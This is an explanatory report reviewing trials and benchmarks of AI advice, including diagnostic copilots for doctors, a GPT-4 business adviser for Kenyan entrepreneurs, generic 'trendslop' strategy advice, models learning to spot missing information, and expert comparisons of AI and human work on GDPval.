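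Doctors who agree with a model's wrong answer might have made the same mistake without it, so agreement can exaggerate the model's influence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested live AI advice in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and that difference could be due to chance.

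The live advice helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it, although consultations with it took 10.7% longer. The benefit in ordinary practice may well be smaller, because the comparison group had no reference materials, which doctors normally have, and at least one author is affiliated with the system's manufacturer.

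Warnings about particular cases may reduce the harm. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes another trial with planted errors, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the 72 doctors also saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic light and accuracy rating based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

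The traffic light is more promising than a general warning because it shows doctors which advice to doubt. But other models may detect an error that a researcher has planted more easily than one they would have made themselves. The overall score also doesn't show whether the traffic light made doctors reject some good advice.

### Why good advice is lost

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors in the diagnosis trial may have asked GPT-4 poor questions. The researchers had refined their instructions before testing the model alone, while the doctors had little or no training. Everett's results fit this explanation, because the customised system came with most of the instructions already written. But poor questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because doctors in the management trial used the ordinary chatbot with only basic training and did as well as the model alone.

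Under-reliance probably contributed too. A doctor can add GPT-4's points to a management plan without giving anything up, but accepting its diagnosis may mean abandoning their own. This explanation is a guess. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that Goh and colleagues did not test any explanation for the lost advantage. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), cautions that the two trials also differed in the information they gave doctors and in their scoring.

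The Kenyan trial provides much stronger evidence of under-reliance. The panel judged about 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed to be safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Officers ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so they must have followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. A system that only counts whether officers respond to an alert could therefore miss most of the unjustified responses.

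Officers in this trial received no extra incentives to follow the advice, unlike in the 2025 study. Stronger encouragement might have improved patients' results, but no trial has tested this.

Bad timing can look like under-reliance. An officer who writes up a visit after the patient has left may agree with an alert but be unable to act on it. Penda's experience suggests this was common enough to matter, but Penda did not run an experiment to measure it. Everett's trial randomised whether doctors saw the advice before or after making their own assessment, and early advice led to better decisions. Early advice might also do more harm when it is wrong, because the doctor has not yet formed an opinion to compare it with.

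Over-reliance explains the results from Pakistan, where half of the recommendations in one group were wrong. At Penda, where few alerts were unsafe, following more of them would probably have improved care. But too much pressure to follow alerts can put patients at risk. During the 2025 coaching, the officers who resolved the most red alerts reached the point of leaving none unresolved at the end of any visit. If about one alert in 25 is unsafe, an officer who does whatever it takes to clear every alert will eventually harm a patient. Penda could reduce that risk by counting an alert as resolved when an officer records a good reason for rejecting it.

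## Business advice by WhatsApp in Kenya

Treatment failures were rare in the Kenyan clinics, which made any benefit hard to detect. Small businesses give researchers more to measure, because revenue and profit change every week. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues used both measures to test an AI adviser with 640 business owners across Kenya. They published the experiment in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

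The researchers recruited owners through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for about a year. The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafes. Nine in ten made a monthly profit between 2,650 and 55,000 Kenyan shillings, or about $15 to $340.

### An adviser with local instructions

The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners access to the adviser on WhatsApp, a messaging service that nearly 90% of Kenyans use. The other 318 received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier studies had found that such guides have almost no effect because few people read them, so they served as a placebo. If only one group had felt it was getting help, that feeling alone might have changed how its members worked or what they told the researchers.

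The adviser was GPT-4 with about a page of added instructions. These described it as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and told it to avoid jargon and costly or high-tech solutions. For example, GPT-4 might normally suggest venture capital to an owner who asks how to raise money, but the instructions steered it towards family, friends or a *chama*, an informal savings group.

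The researchers instructed GPT-4 to learn about the business first, then offer three to five "actionable, easy-to-implement strategies", with the benefits of each and steps for carrying it out. An owner could type a strategy's number to get three to five more tips on it. The researchers spent about four months developing the adviser and revised it after feedback from Kenyan business owners.

They also warned owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to follow. Owners were told to describe their situation in detail to get better advice. A farmer, for example, should mention the crop, the size of the plot and any drought.

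### Profit as a measure of usefulness

Owners reported their revenue and profit for the past 7 and 30 days in three surveys before the adviser was available and four in the two months afterwards. Revenue meant all the money collected from customers. Profit meant what was left after expenses and employees' wages, but before the owner's own pay. Owners entered zero if all their businesses had closed.

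The researchers converted the four figures to standard deviations and averaged them into one index. They capped extreme values so that a few very successful businesses would not dominate, and adjusted for how each business had done before.

Profit comes close to measuring the value of an answer as defined at the start of this report, and it accounts for the cost of acting on advice. A reviewer might rate an advertising plan as highly actionable, but profit is measured after paying for the advertisements.

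Profit is an imperfect measure. Owners reported it themselves, often without full accounts. Two months is also short, so a new sign that would pay for itself in six months could appear as a loss. And a food stall that takes customers from the stall next door makes more profit, but the neighbourhood is no better off.

### An average that hid a split

The adviser had no clear effect on average. The researchers had planned in advance to look separately at owners whose businesses had performed below and above the median before the experiment. The table gives the estimates from the working papers by Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024).

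| Owners | Effect on the index, in standard deviations (plausible range) | Approximate change in revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 3–4% higher |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | 8% lower |
| Above the median beforehand | +0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | 15% higher |

The published abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker owners and says the stronger owners "may have benefited by over 15%". The "may" is important because, if the percentages scale with the index, the plausible range for the stronger owners runs from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 30%. The range for the weaker owners is a loss of about 3% to 13%. The gain is harder to estimate because a few of the stronger businesses earned far more than the rest.

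There is stronger evidence that the two halves differed than that the better half gained. The researchers had planned to compare owners by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a clear difference, and it still did after a correction for testing all three (p = 0.03). But the estimated gap shrank between versions of the paper, from 0.27 standard deviations to just over 0.20.

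The result also depends partly on how the index is scaled. The researchers registered four versions of the index, and the effects were weakest on the two that measure something close to percentage changes. They set those two aside because such scales are too sensitive to businesses reporting zero. Their objection is reasonable, but repeating the experiment would be more convincing than any choice of scale.

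The effects are large given how little people used the adviser. Half of those who tried it sent about nine messages or fewer. But a single decision, such as a price cut, could change a small shop's profit by 10%.

The split reverses the pattern in the BCG shoe task, where weaker consultants seemed to gain the most. Consultants could paste GPT-4's text into their answers, but shopkeepers had to decide which suggestion to try and then carry it out.

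Human advice might produce a similar split between weaker and stronger owners, but most studies of training have not reported results for the two groups separately. According to Otis and colleagues, in-person training raises small businesses' profits by about 10% on average, and by about 15% when it includes features such as mentoring. But training costs hundreds of dollars per person, compared with a few dollars for the AI adviser, so even a 3% average gain from the AI could be worthwhile if a larger trial confirmed it.

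### Harder problems or worse choices

The researchers changed their explanation for the split. In the first working paper, from February 2024, they argued that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. They used a program to score each question's difficulty by whether its meaning was closer to a question from a business in serious trouble or to one from a business with few problems. A question from a shop owner facing bankruptcy scored near the top, and one from an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on expansion scored near the bottom. Weaker owners' questions were harder by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

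The published paper instead concludes that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, and that the difference came from which advice they carried out. In a revised working paper, Otis and colleagues had trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was in the weaker or stronger half. The program was right 49.2% of the time, no better than guessing the same half every time. A program that used the adviser's replies did no better.

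This test is too weak to rule out the first explanation. If the two groups' questions differed only in difficulty, by 0.22 standard deviations, even a perfect program would be right only about 54% of the time, which is within the plausible range for the actual program's accuracy (42% to 58%). Weaker owners may have had somewhat harder problems and also chosen worse advice.

The evidence about owners' choices comes from surveys in which they described recent changes to their businesses. The researchers searched these descriptions for words related to discounts and advertising, and for mentions of the AI adviser. The percentages for owners with the adviser are estimates that adjust for how much each owner wrote.

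| | Weaker owners, guides → AI | Stronger owners, guides → AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned discounts or advertising | 41% → 53% | 55% → 50% |
| Mentioned the AI adviser | 0.6% → 2.5% | 0.6% → 11% |

Among stronger owners, those with the adviser also used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than those with the guides. Otis and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger owners with the adviser made changes specific to their businesses. They argue that weaker owners picked generic suggestions, such as lowering prices and advertising, and that these cost them more than the extra customers brought in.

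The table doesn't fully fit this account, because stronger owners without AI mentioned discounts and advertising most often, and the two groups with AI mentioned them about equally. These tactics can't be bad for every business, and may help a shop with healthy profit margins but hurt one that barely covers its costs. The word search was also crude. For example, it counted free delivery as a discount and didn't distinguish a small price cut from a ruinous one.

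The researchers didn't randomly assign owners to follow particular suggestions, so the experiment can't show that poor choices caused the losses. Stronger owners might have carried out the same ideas more skilfully or had more money to spend on them. The researchers also ran planned tests of seven other possible explanations, including better management, better use of time and more innovation, and found no consistent pattern.

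### A milk seller and a fast-food owner

The paper's appendix includes two full conversations that show how the choice of advice might matter. One is with a milk seller from the weaker half, who had lost some customers after passing on a supplier's price increase. The seller asked how to make customers understand.

The adviser listed five strategies, including an honest explanation and small gifts such as tea leaves. The seller typed "5", for flexible pricing, and got five more tips. These included a free litre for anyone buying ten and an occasional "buy one get one free" offer.

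These instructions are clear, but following them could be expensive, and the adviser never asked what the milk cost. Suppose the seller bought milk for 50 shillings a litre and sold it for 60. Ten litres would normally earn a profit of 100 shillings. Adding a free litre would cut that to 50, so the seller would have to sell twice as much to make the same profit. "Buy one get one free" would lose 40 shillings on every pair of litres. These prices are invented, and the conversation doesn't show whether the seller tried either offer.

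When the seller later asked what else to sell, the adviser suggested cheese and yoghurt. The seller could not find a reliable supplier, and customers didn't like the new products. After the seller reported that yoghurt had failed, the adviser still didn't ask what had gone wrong, and suggested making cheese, delivering milk, selling desserts, finding more wholesale customers and running workshops.

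The other conversation is with a fast-food owner from the stronger half, whose business stood beside a busy minibus terminus. The adviser's first list was just as generic: a distinctive menu, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and cleanliness. But this owner objected that new dishes would cost more to make, that the customers had low or middle incomes, and that community events might be too expensive.

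The adviser then suggested cheap local ingredients, smaller portions and paper loyalty cards. The owner tried a new special meal, reported fair returns, and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The adviser recommended adding one dish at a time. It suggested asking customers for their opinions. The owner pointed out that many were travellers passing through, so the adviser recommended asking the regulars.

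The fast-food owner supplied the local knowledge that made the advice fit. The milk seller described problems too, but mostly chose a number from the list or asked for new ideas. The researchers chose both conversations as illustrations and don't report how either business's profits changed.

Other stronger owners described more specific changes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers, describes a cybercafe that started renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that introduced a popular detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers. A poultry farmer in the appendix bought better chicks on the adviser's recommendation and reported selling them for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150.

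Examples from weaker owners include discounts on purchases above 1,000 shillings, social media advertisements and a shop painted to attract attention. The researchers picked examples that were especially typical of the difference between the groups, so the contrast is sharper than in a random selection. Even so, the poultry farmer also cut some prices slightly to compete.

### Choosing from a practical list

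The adviser's replies would score well on most measures of actionability, including the PEMAT checklist. The instructions also kept most suggestions affordable. But the owner still had to choose what to do from the lists, which was the hardest part of the decision.

Suppose a list contains five suggestions, two that would raise a shop's profit by 10% and three that would lower it by 5%. An owner who picks at random gains 1% on average, one who recognises a good suggestion gains 10%, and one who picks a familiar but unsuitable discount loses 5%. A rating of the whole list can't distinguish these results, because all three owners received the same text.

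The weaker owners seem to have lost more by misusing the advice than they gained from the information in it. A longer list may increase that loss, because it adds plausible options to choose between. Owners who used the adviser received about two dozen suggestions on average.

The general warning at the start evidently didn't prevent the losses. The researchers suggest more specific protections, such as collecting details about a business before giving advice, using its financial records, and warning owners about tactics that destroy profit margins. The assistant might have helped the milk seller by asking for the cost of a litre and then calculating how many extra sales each discount would need. The experiment did not test any of these changes.

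Current models could probably do that calculation easily, and they may ask better questions than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they would still depend on what the owner tells them. Newer models also give generic advice about company strategy, as the next section shows.

### Later experiments with entrepreneurs

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is the closest follow-up, a registered trial with 332 small-business owners in Kampala. Half of them got a customised language model to help them understand customers and increase demand. The trial is measuring business practices, sales and profits, but it runs until the end of 2027 and has no published results. It has about half as many owners as the Kenyan experiment, so it may be too small to detect a similar split.

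Results are more encouraging for businesses that learned how to use AI. In an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, discussed by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) showed some of them how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes ongoing research in the Czech Republic in which small and medium-sized firms' profits grew after their workers received AI training. Neither study shows whether a chatbot's advice helps a struggling shopkeeper, and fast-growing start-ups are probably more like Kenya's stronger business owners than its weaker ones.

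Two other trials, which cover smaller businesses, have not published results. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) is testing a short online course that combines an introduction to generative AI with basic business practices such as marketing and inventory management. The business training might help owners judge the AI's suggestions. In Tanzania, Innovations for Poverty Action is working on a randomised pilot of voice-based training and an AI voice assistant for women entrepreneurs, which could reach owners who find long written lists difficult.

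## Strategic advice that stays the same when the company changes

The shopkeepers in Kenya received lists of ideas that would suit almost any small business, and had to work out which ones suited theirs. Executives who ask newer models about strategy can face the same problem. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven leading models to choose between two strategies for a company. The models usually chose the same strategy whatever the company was like.

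### Seven trade-offs

*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers ran about 15,000 simulations with models including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each simulation, they asked a model to settle one of seven trade-offs.

One trade-off was between differentiation and low cost. A company that differentiates spends more on a distinctive product or brand and hopes that customers will pay enough extra to cover it. A company that competes on cost makes an ordinary product more cheaply than its rivals and wins customers with a lower price. Either strategy can be profitable, as it is for some luxury hotels and budget airlines.

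The other six trade-offs were:

- exploring new ideas or making more of existing ones
- the short term or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- radical or gradual change
- centralised or decentralised control
- using AI to automate jobs or to help the people who do them.

University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* found that nearly all the models recommended differentiation, long-term plans and using AI to help workers. They differed mainly on exploration, which ChatGPT tended to favour while others leaned towards existing strengths. When the models did not have to choose, they often recommended both options. Many strategy scholars consider that risky, because a company that tries to be both distinctive and cheap may end up with no clear priority.

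Romasanta and colleagues call this pattern "trendslop", meaning advice that follows popular management ideas instead of the company's circumstances. They attribute it to the models' training text, where words such as "augmentation" have more positive connotations than "commoditization". *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on which strategic tasks suit language models, similarly argues that the models' answers depend on how often patterns occur in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but the simulations can't confirm it because they varied the questions, not the training text.

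### How far the answers moved

The researchers varied the company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the form of the question. Some prompts were open, while others asked for arguments for and against each option. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports that offering the models rewards for varying their answers also changed little.

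Romasanta and colleagues conclude that better prompts and richer context had a "limited effect". The only available figure comes second-hand from a newsletter, Weekly AI Marketing Brief, which reports that detailed company context shifted the recommendations by about 11%.

That number is hard to judge without knowing how often the added details should have changed the answer. A shift of 11 percentage points would be about right if the details made low cost the better strategy for one company in ten, but far too small if they did so for half of the companies.

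The names of the options may also have affected the models' answers. The researchers contrasted differentiation with "commoditization", which in business usually means the misfortune of a product becoming so similar to its rivals that it can compete only on price. Few managers would choose that, including many who would happily run a low-cost company. A fairer test would offer a choice between "charge more for a distinctive product" and "charge less by operating more cheaply". If the preference for differentiation disappeared, that would show the models had been reacting to the wording.

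### A steady answer can be a sensible default

Rogelberg reports that the researchers expected the models to make varied choices if they were using the details of each situation. That follows only if the details favoured different choices. A forced choice between two broad strategies has no established correct answer, and knowing that a company is a start-up does not settle whether it should be distinctive or cheap.

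When a company's description doesn't show which strategy would suit it, always giving the same answer can be better than varying it. Suppose 70% of such companies do better by differentiating and 30% by competing on low cost. A model that always recommends differentiation is right 70% of the time. A model that randomly recommends differentiation in 70% of cases and low cost in the other 30% is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

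The preference for long-term plans is harder to defend. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen, it persisted even when short-term measures might decide whether the company survived. A company that can't pay next month's wages needs cash before a ten-year plan, so the advice should change when the description includes such a fact.

A good default for one company can also become a poor one when its rivals follow it. If nine of ten hotels in a town go upmarket on the same advice, the tenth might do best by being cheap. A model given only one company's question cannot account for this unless it considers what competitors are likely to do.

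### Two hinge makers

A stricter test would use pairs of cases that differ only in the one fact that decides the answer. For example, a company makes a million door hinges a year at $8 each and sells them for $10. It could develop a quieter hinge that costs $8.50 to make, or buy faster machines that cut the cost of the current hinge to $7. The two projects cost the same, and the company can afford only one. It will sell a million hinges a year either way, and the owner wants the highest annual profit.

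In the first case, the customers are furniture makers who have agreed to pay $12 for the quieter hinge or $10 for the current one. In the second, they are builders who will pay $10 for any hinge that meets the safety standard.

| Customers | Annual profit with the quieter hinge | Annual profit with faster machines |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture makers | **$3.5 million** | $3.0 million |
| Builders | $1.5 million | **$3.0 million** |

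The first company should differentiate its product, and the second should cut costs. A model that recommended the quieter hinge to both would have failed to use the context that decides the answer, and its advice would cost the second company $1.5 million a year.

Researchers would need many such pairs, and would have to run each one several times with the options in both orders. They could then measure how much the decisive fact matters to a model:

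sensitivity = P(recommends differentiation when it is right) − P(recommends differentiation when it is wrong)

If a model recommends differentiation in 95% of the cases where that strategy is right and 85% of the cases where it is wrong, its sensitivity is only 0.10, the difference between the two rates. A model with rates of 95% and 15% would have a sensitivity of 0.80. Both models might recommend differentiation equally often in a test where low cost was never the right strategy.

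The test should also change facts that don't matter, such as the company's name, to check that the advice stays the same. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) suggests that the abilities that let leading models analyse problems accurately may also make them prone to framing effects that simpler models are too crude to show. A model could therefore overlook who the customers are, yet change its advice when the owner rewords the question.

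Poor use of context can produce bold advice as well as cautious, fashionable advice. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tested models on moving resources around a company whose departments had different information and conflicting interests. It lists both excessive consensus-seeking and "context-insensitive boldness" among the failures.

### When the facts do not settle the answer

Now suppose the owner of the hinge company asks which project to choose but doesn't mention the customers. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, argues that no answer to such a question can have all three of these qualities:

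- **Correctness:** the answer follows logically from the facts in the question.
- **Neutrality:** the answer doesn't favour one option unless those facts justify it.
- **Decisiveness:** the answer names one option.

Venugopal's main example is a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while student B has 8.7 and severe need. A committee that rewards grades should choose A, and one that puts need first should choose B. A committee that cares about both could score each student as

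score = α × grades + (1 − α) × need

where α is the weight it gives to grades. The question doesn't state α, so a model that names a student must supply a weight of its own. If it doesn't tell the committee, it has made part of the decision for them.

Even if the committee agrees to give grades a weight of 70%, that may not settle which student wins. If the model divides grades by 10 and counts moderate need as 0.5 and severe need as 1, B wins by 0.91 to 0.82. If it instead gives 1 to the student who ranks higher on each measure and 0 to the other, A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. The model's method of putting grades and need on the same scale can therefore be enough to favour one student.

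The facts also don't support saying that both students are equally deserving. Similarly, models that recommend both strategies to a company assume, without support, that combining them is better than concentrating on one, even though the advice sounds balanced.

The argument, which Venugopal presents as a conjecture, is almost automatically true under these definitions. If the facts allow either A or B, neither choice follows from them, so any single recommendation fails on correctness, whether or not it is neutral. Asking the committee what it values is both correct and neutral, so the conflict is between decisiveness and the other two qualities together.

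The definition of correctness is also too strict for most practical advice. The bridge manager at the start didn't know whether the bridge was unsafe, but a 20% risk and the consequences of each choice were enough to justify closing it. Probabilities can substitute for an unknown fact but not for an unknown goal, so a committee can't use them to decide whether to reward grades or need.

### Training models to notice what is missing

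A model can request a missing fact only if it detects that the fact is missing. In their October 2026 experiment, Yamin and colleagues trained six small models to do this for yes-or-no decisions like the bridge manager's.

In one case, an adviser is deciding whether to offer support to a student who has passed none of nine courses. In the complete version, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so support is justified if the risk of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. The incomplete version replaces the cost of unnecessary support with the fact that support takes about 45 minutes. The two sentences are of similar length, so a model couldn't spot the gap from a shorter prompt.

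Half of the cases were complete, and the rest lacked one or both costs. The models had to estimate the probability, identify any missing costs from a menu, and recommend an action only if the case was complete.

Before training, models that answered without written reasoning correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11–43% of cases. Always answering "enough information" would have scored 50%, so they must also have misjudged some cases where nothing was missing. Asking them to reason step by step helped the larger models, but none scored above 87%. After training on short answers, the smallest of Google's Gemma models scored 85% and the other five models scored at least 93%, with the best reaching 99.7%.

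The trained models did less well when a case was complete and they had to decide. In 12–27% of complete cases, they chose an action that contradicted their own probability estimate. The untrained models did worse than this when they gave short answers, but four of the six did better when they reasoned step by step. Learning to spot gaps and make decisions in the same reply seems to have made the decisions worse.

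Yamin and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting the task between two trained models. The first checked whether a case was complete and passed complete cases to the second, which was trained only to decide. The second model's decisions contradicted its own probabilities in 2–18% of the cases it received. For five of the six models, this arrangement got the whole task right in 88–99% of cases, compared with 78–94% across all six when a single trained model did everything.

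The test made gaps easier to notice than they are in ordinary conversation, because the menu listed what might be missing. An owner who asks about hinges doesn't list what they might have left out, such as information about their customers. The models were also small, so their low scores before training are weak evidence about how today's leading models would do.

Declining to recommend anything may also be too cautious. If the student has an 80% chance of dropping out, support is worthwhile as long as unnecessary support costs less than 0.8 / 0.2 × 1,000 = 4,000. An adviser who knows that support takes 45 minutes can probably tell that it costs less than that. The experiment treats the 45 minutes as irrelevant and accepts only withholding a decision as the right response, but "Offer support unless it would cost more than 4,000" would be more useful.

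### Asking, giving conditions or recommending

A model that notices a gap can ask about it, give conditional advice, or recommend one option and state its assumptions. Venugopal suggests asking when the user has given no criterion, giving conditional advice when several are plausible, and recommending one option when the user needs a decision. These situations overlap, and the scholarship question fits all three if the committee meets in an hour.

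It is better to choose between replies by their value. Suppose 60% of hinge companies sell to furniture makers on the terms above, the other 40% sell to builders, and the model has these figures. The owner knows which group the company sells to but hasn't told the model.

| Reply | Expected annual profit |
|---|---|
| "Make the quieter hinge" | $2.7 million |
| "Buy the machines" | $3.0 million |
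| A question that the owner answers, followed by the right advice | $3.3 million |
| Conditional advice that the owner applies correctly | $3.3 million |

If all these companies must get the same recommendation, the machines are the better choice, even though the quieter hinge is right for most of them. Wrongly choosing the machines costs $0.5 million, compared with $1.5 million for the hinge.

Asking the owner a question is worth $300,000 a year more than giving the best single recommendation, if the owner replies. A good question also shows people which fact matters. Many participants in the Oxford trial couldn't tell this when they described their symptoms. But every question delays the answer, and some people will ignore the question or not know how to reply.

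Conditional advice doesn't need a reply from the owner. The model could write, "If your customers will pay more than $11.50 for a quieter hinge, make it. Otherwise, buy the machines." But the owner has to apply the condition, and might confuse what customers say they like with what they will pay for. If owners got this wrong more than a third of the time, whichever kind of customer they had, the plain recommendation to buy the machines would be better. An answer with six conditions would be even harder to apply.

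Some evidence suggests that resolving ambiguities first improves business advice. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave 30 management scenarios to four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models looked for ambiguities, and human experts then resolved them. For instance, an instruction to repeat what worked "during the economic crisis" could refer to 2008 or 2020.

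The models' answers improved for strategic, tactical and everyday decisions. They improved most at staying within constraints, such as a budget. Part of that gain is to be expected, because a model can stay within a limit more easily once someone has stated it. An automated grader, which the researchers checked against human judgements, scored the answers for actionability and three other qualities. No manager acted on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have led to better outcomes.

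Clarification can also fail when the manager's reply is wrong. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave models instructions based on flawed assumptions, and some objected while others complied. If a hinge maker replied that customers will "obviously" pay $12, a useful adviser would ask whether any have agreed to. Managers may also have reasons not to clarify. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite research showing that vague goals can help organisations stay flexible and keep people with different aims on the same side.

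A short reply can combine all three approaches: "Buy the machines, unless your customers have agreed to pay more than $11.50 for a quieter hinge. Have they?" This gives an owner in a hurry the best available default and lets an owner who knows the customers correct it straight away.

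## Whether professionals would use the finished work

The owner of the hinge company needed only a sentence or two of advice, but professionals often ask AI for finished work, such as a budget spreadsheet, a slide deck or a change to a program. A client, manager or colleague then has to decide whether to use it. Researchers have studied that decision by asking experts whether they prefer AI work to a professional's, software developers whether they would accept AI-written code, and office workers about the AI work their colleagues send them.

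### Experts choose between AI and human work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from real jobs. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, OpenAI picked the occupations that are done mainly on a computer and whose workers earn the most in total.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned examples of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product the professional delivered. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which would take an expert an average of nearly seven hours each.

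To grade the published tasks, another expert from the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked unlabelled work from AIs and humans. Each comparison took more than an hour. A win means the expert preferred the AI's work, and a tie means the expert rated the two equally good. However, xAI's model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so some graders could have guessed which work came from an AI.

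Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. It was especially good at appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A single preference score therefore mixes surface quality with correctness. The experts had the reference files, so they were better placed to tell the two apart than the graders in the BCG experiment who gave high coherence scores to wrong recommendations. Even so, two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

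### What a win or a loss says about use

An expert who prefers one document to another might be willing to use both or neither. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review a sample of cases where the first expert had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's. The new reviewers rated GPT-5's work as bad or catastrophic in about 29% of these cases, including about 3% where it would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real life. They preferred GPT-5's work in another 23%, and found it acceptable but weaker than the human's in the remaining half or so.

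GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If experts would have used everything that won or tied, at most about 18% of its work was unfit for use, so the usable share may have been about twice the win rate.

The researchers also estimated whether trying a model first would save an expert time. In their simplest scenario, the expert reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough:

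T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here, T is the expected time, M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert needs to review the model's work (109 minutes on average), w is the win rate, and H is the time the expert would need without AI (404 minutes on average). The times below follow from these averages and the published speed ratios.

| Model | Win rate | Expected time per task | Compared with working alone |
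|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 60 minutes slower |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 6 minutes faster |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 31 minutes faster |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 44 minutes faster |

GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than an expert, but having someone check the work removes most of that advantage. A model has to succeed more than about 27% of the time (109 / 404) to save more time than the review takes. At a success rate of 85%, the expected time would fall to just under three hours.

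The formula understates the models' usefulness by assuming that experts redo work that lost the comparison but was good enough to use. It also overstates their usefulness by assuming that the reviewer notices everything that is unfit to use. That assumption is unsafe, as shown by the consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong brand and the doctors who accepted planted errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

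### Scores in 2026

Models improved quickly on these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About six months earlier, the best score was below 50%.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score, so the most recent comparisons come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. It runs a version called GDPval-AA on OpenAI's tasks. An AI judge compares the work of two models at a time, and the results become Elo ratings, a system first used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings, d, gives the chance that the judge prefers the higher-rated model's work:

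P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis reset the scale in June 2026 so that human experts' work rates about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866. If v2.1 uses the same reference point, the rating formula implies that the judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work to an expert's more than 99% of the time.

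Leading models now clearly beat the human deliverables on these tasks, but the 99% figure is less certain. Elo ratings are unreliable across such large gaps, and an AI judge may favour features that experts care about less. OpenAI's automated grader, trained on the original tasks, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other.

A more capable model can also produce work that judges like less. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra averaged 24 turns per task and Sol averaged 45, so Astra may have stopped refining its work sooner.

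Beating a human competitor is also easier than meeting every requirement. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Astra met all the criteria in 31% of attempts and Sol in 27%. The tasks differ from GDPval's, and a human expert might not meet every criterion either. But a client may reject a document that meets nine of a contract's ten requirements, even if it is much better than the alternative.

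AA-Briefcase, another of the company's tests, gives separate scores for the quality of a model's analysis, the quality of its presentation, and the share of rubric items it meets (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The headline rating combines all three, so a buyer who mainly cares about the analysis would need to look at the separate scores.

### Unclear briefs and second drafts

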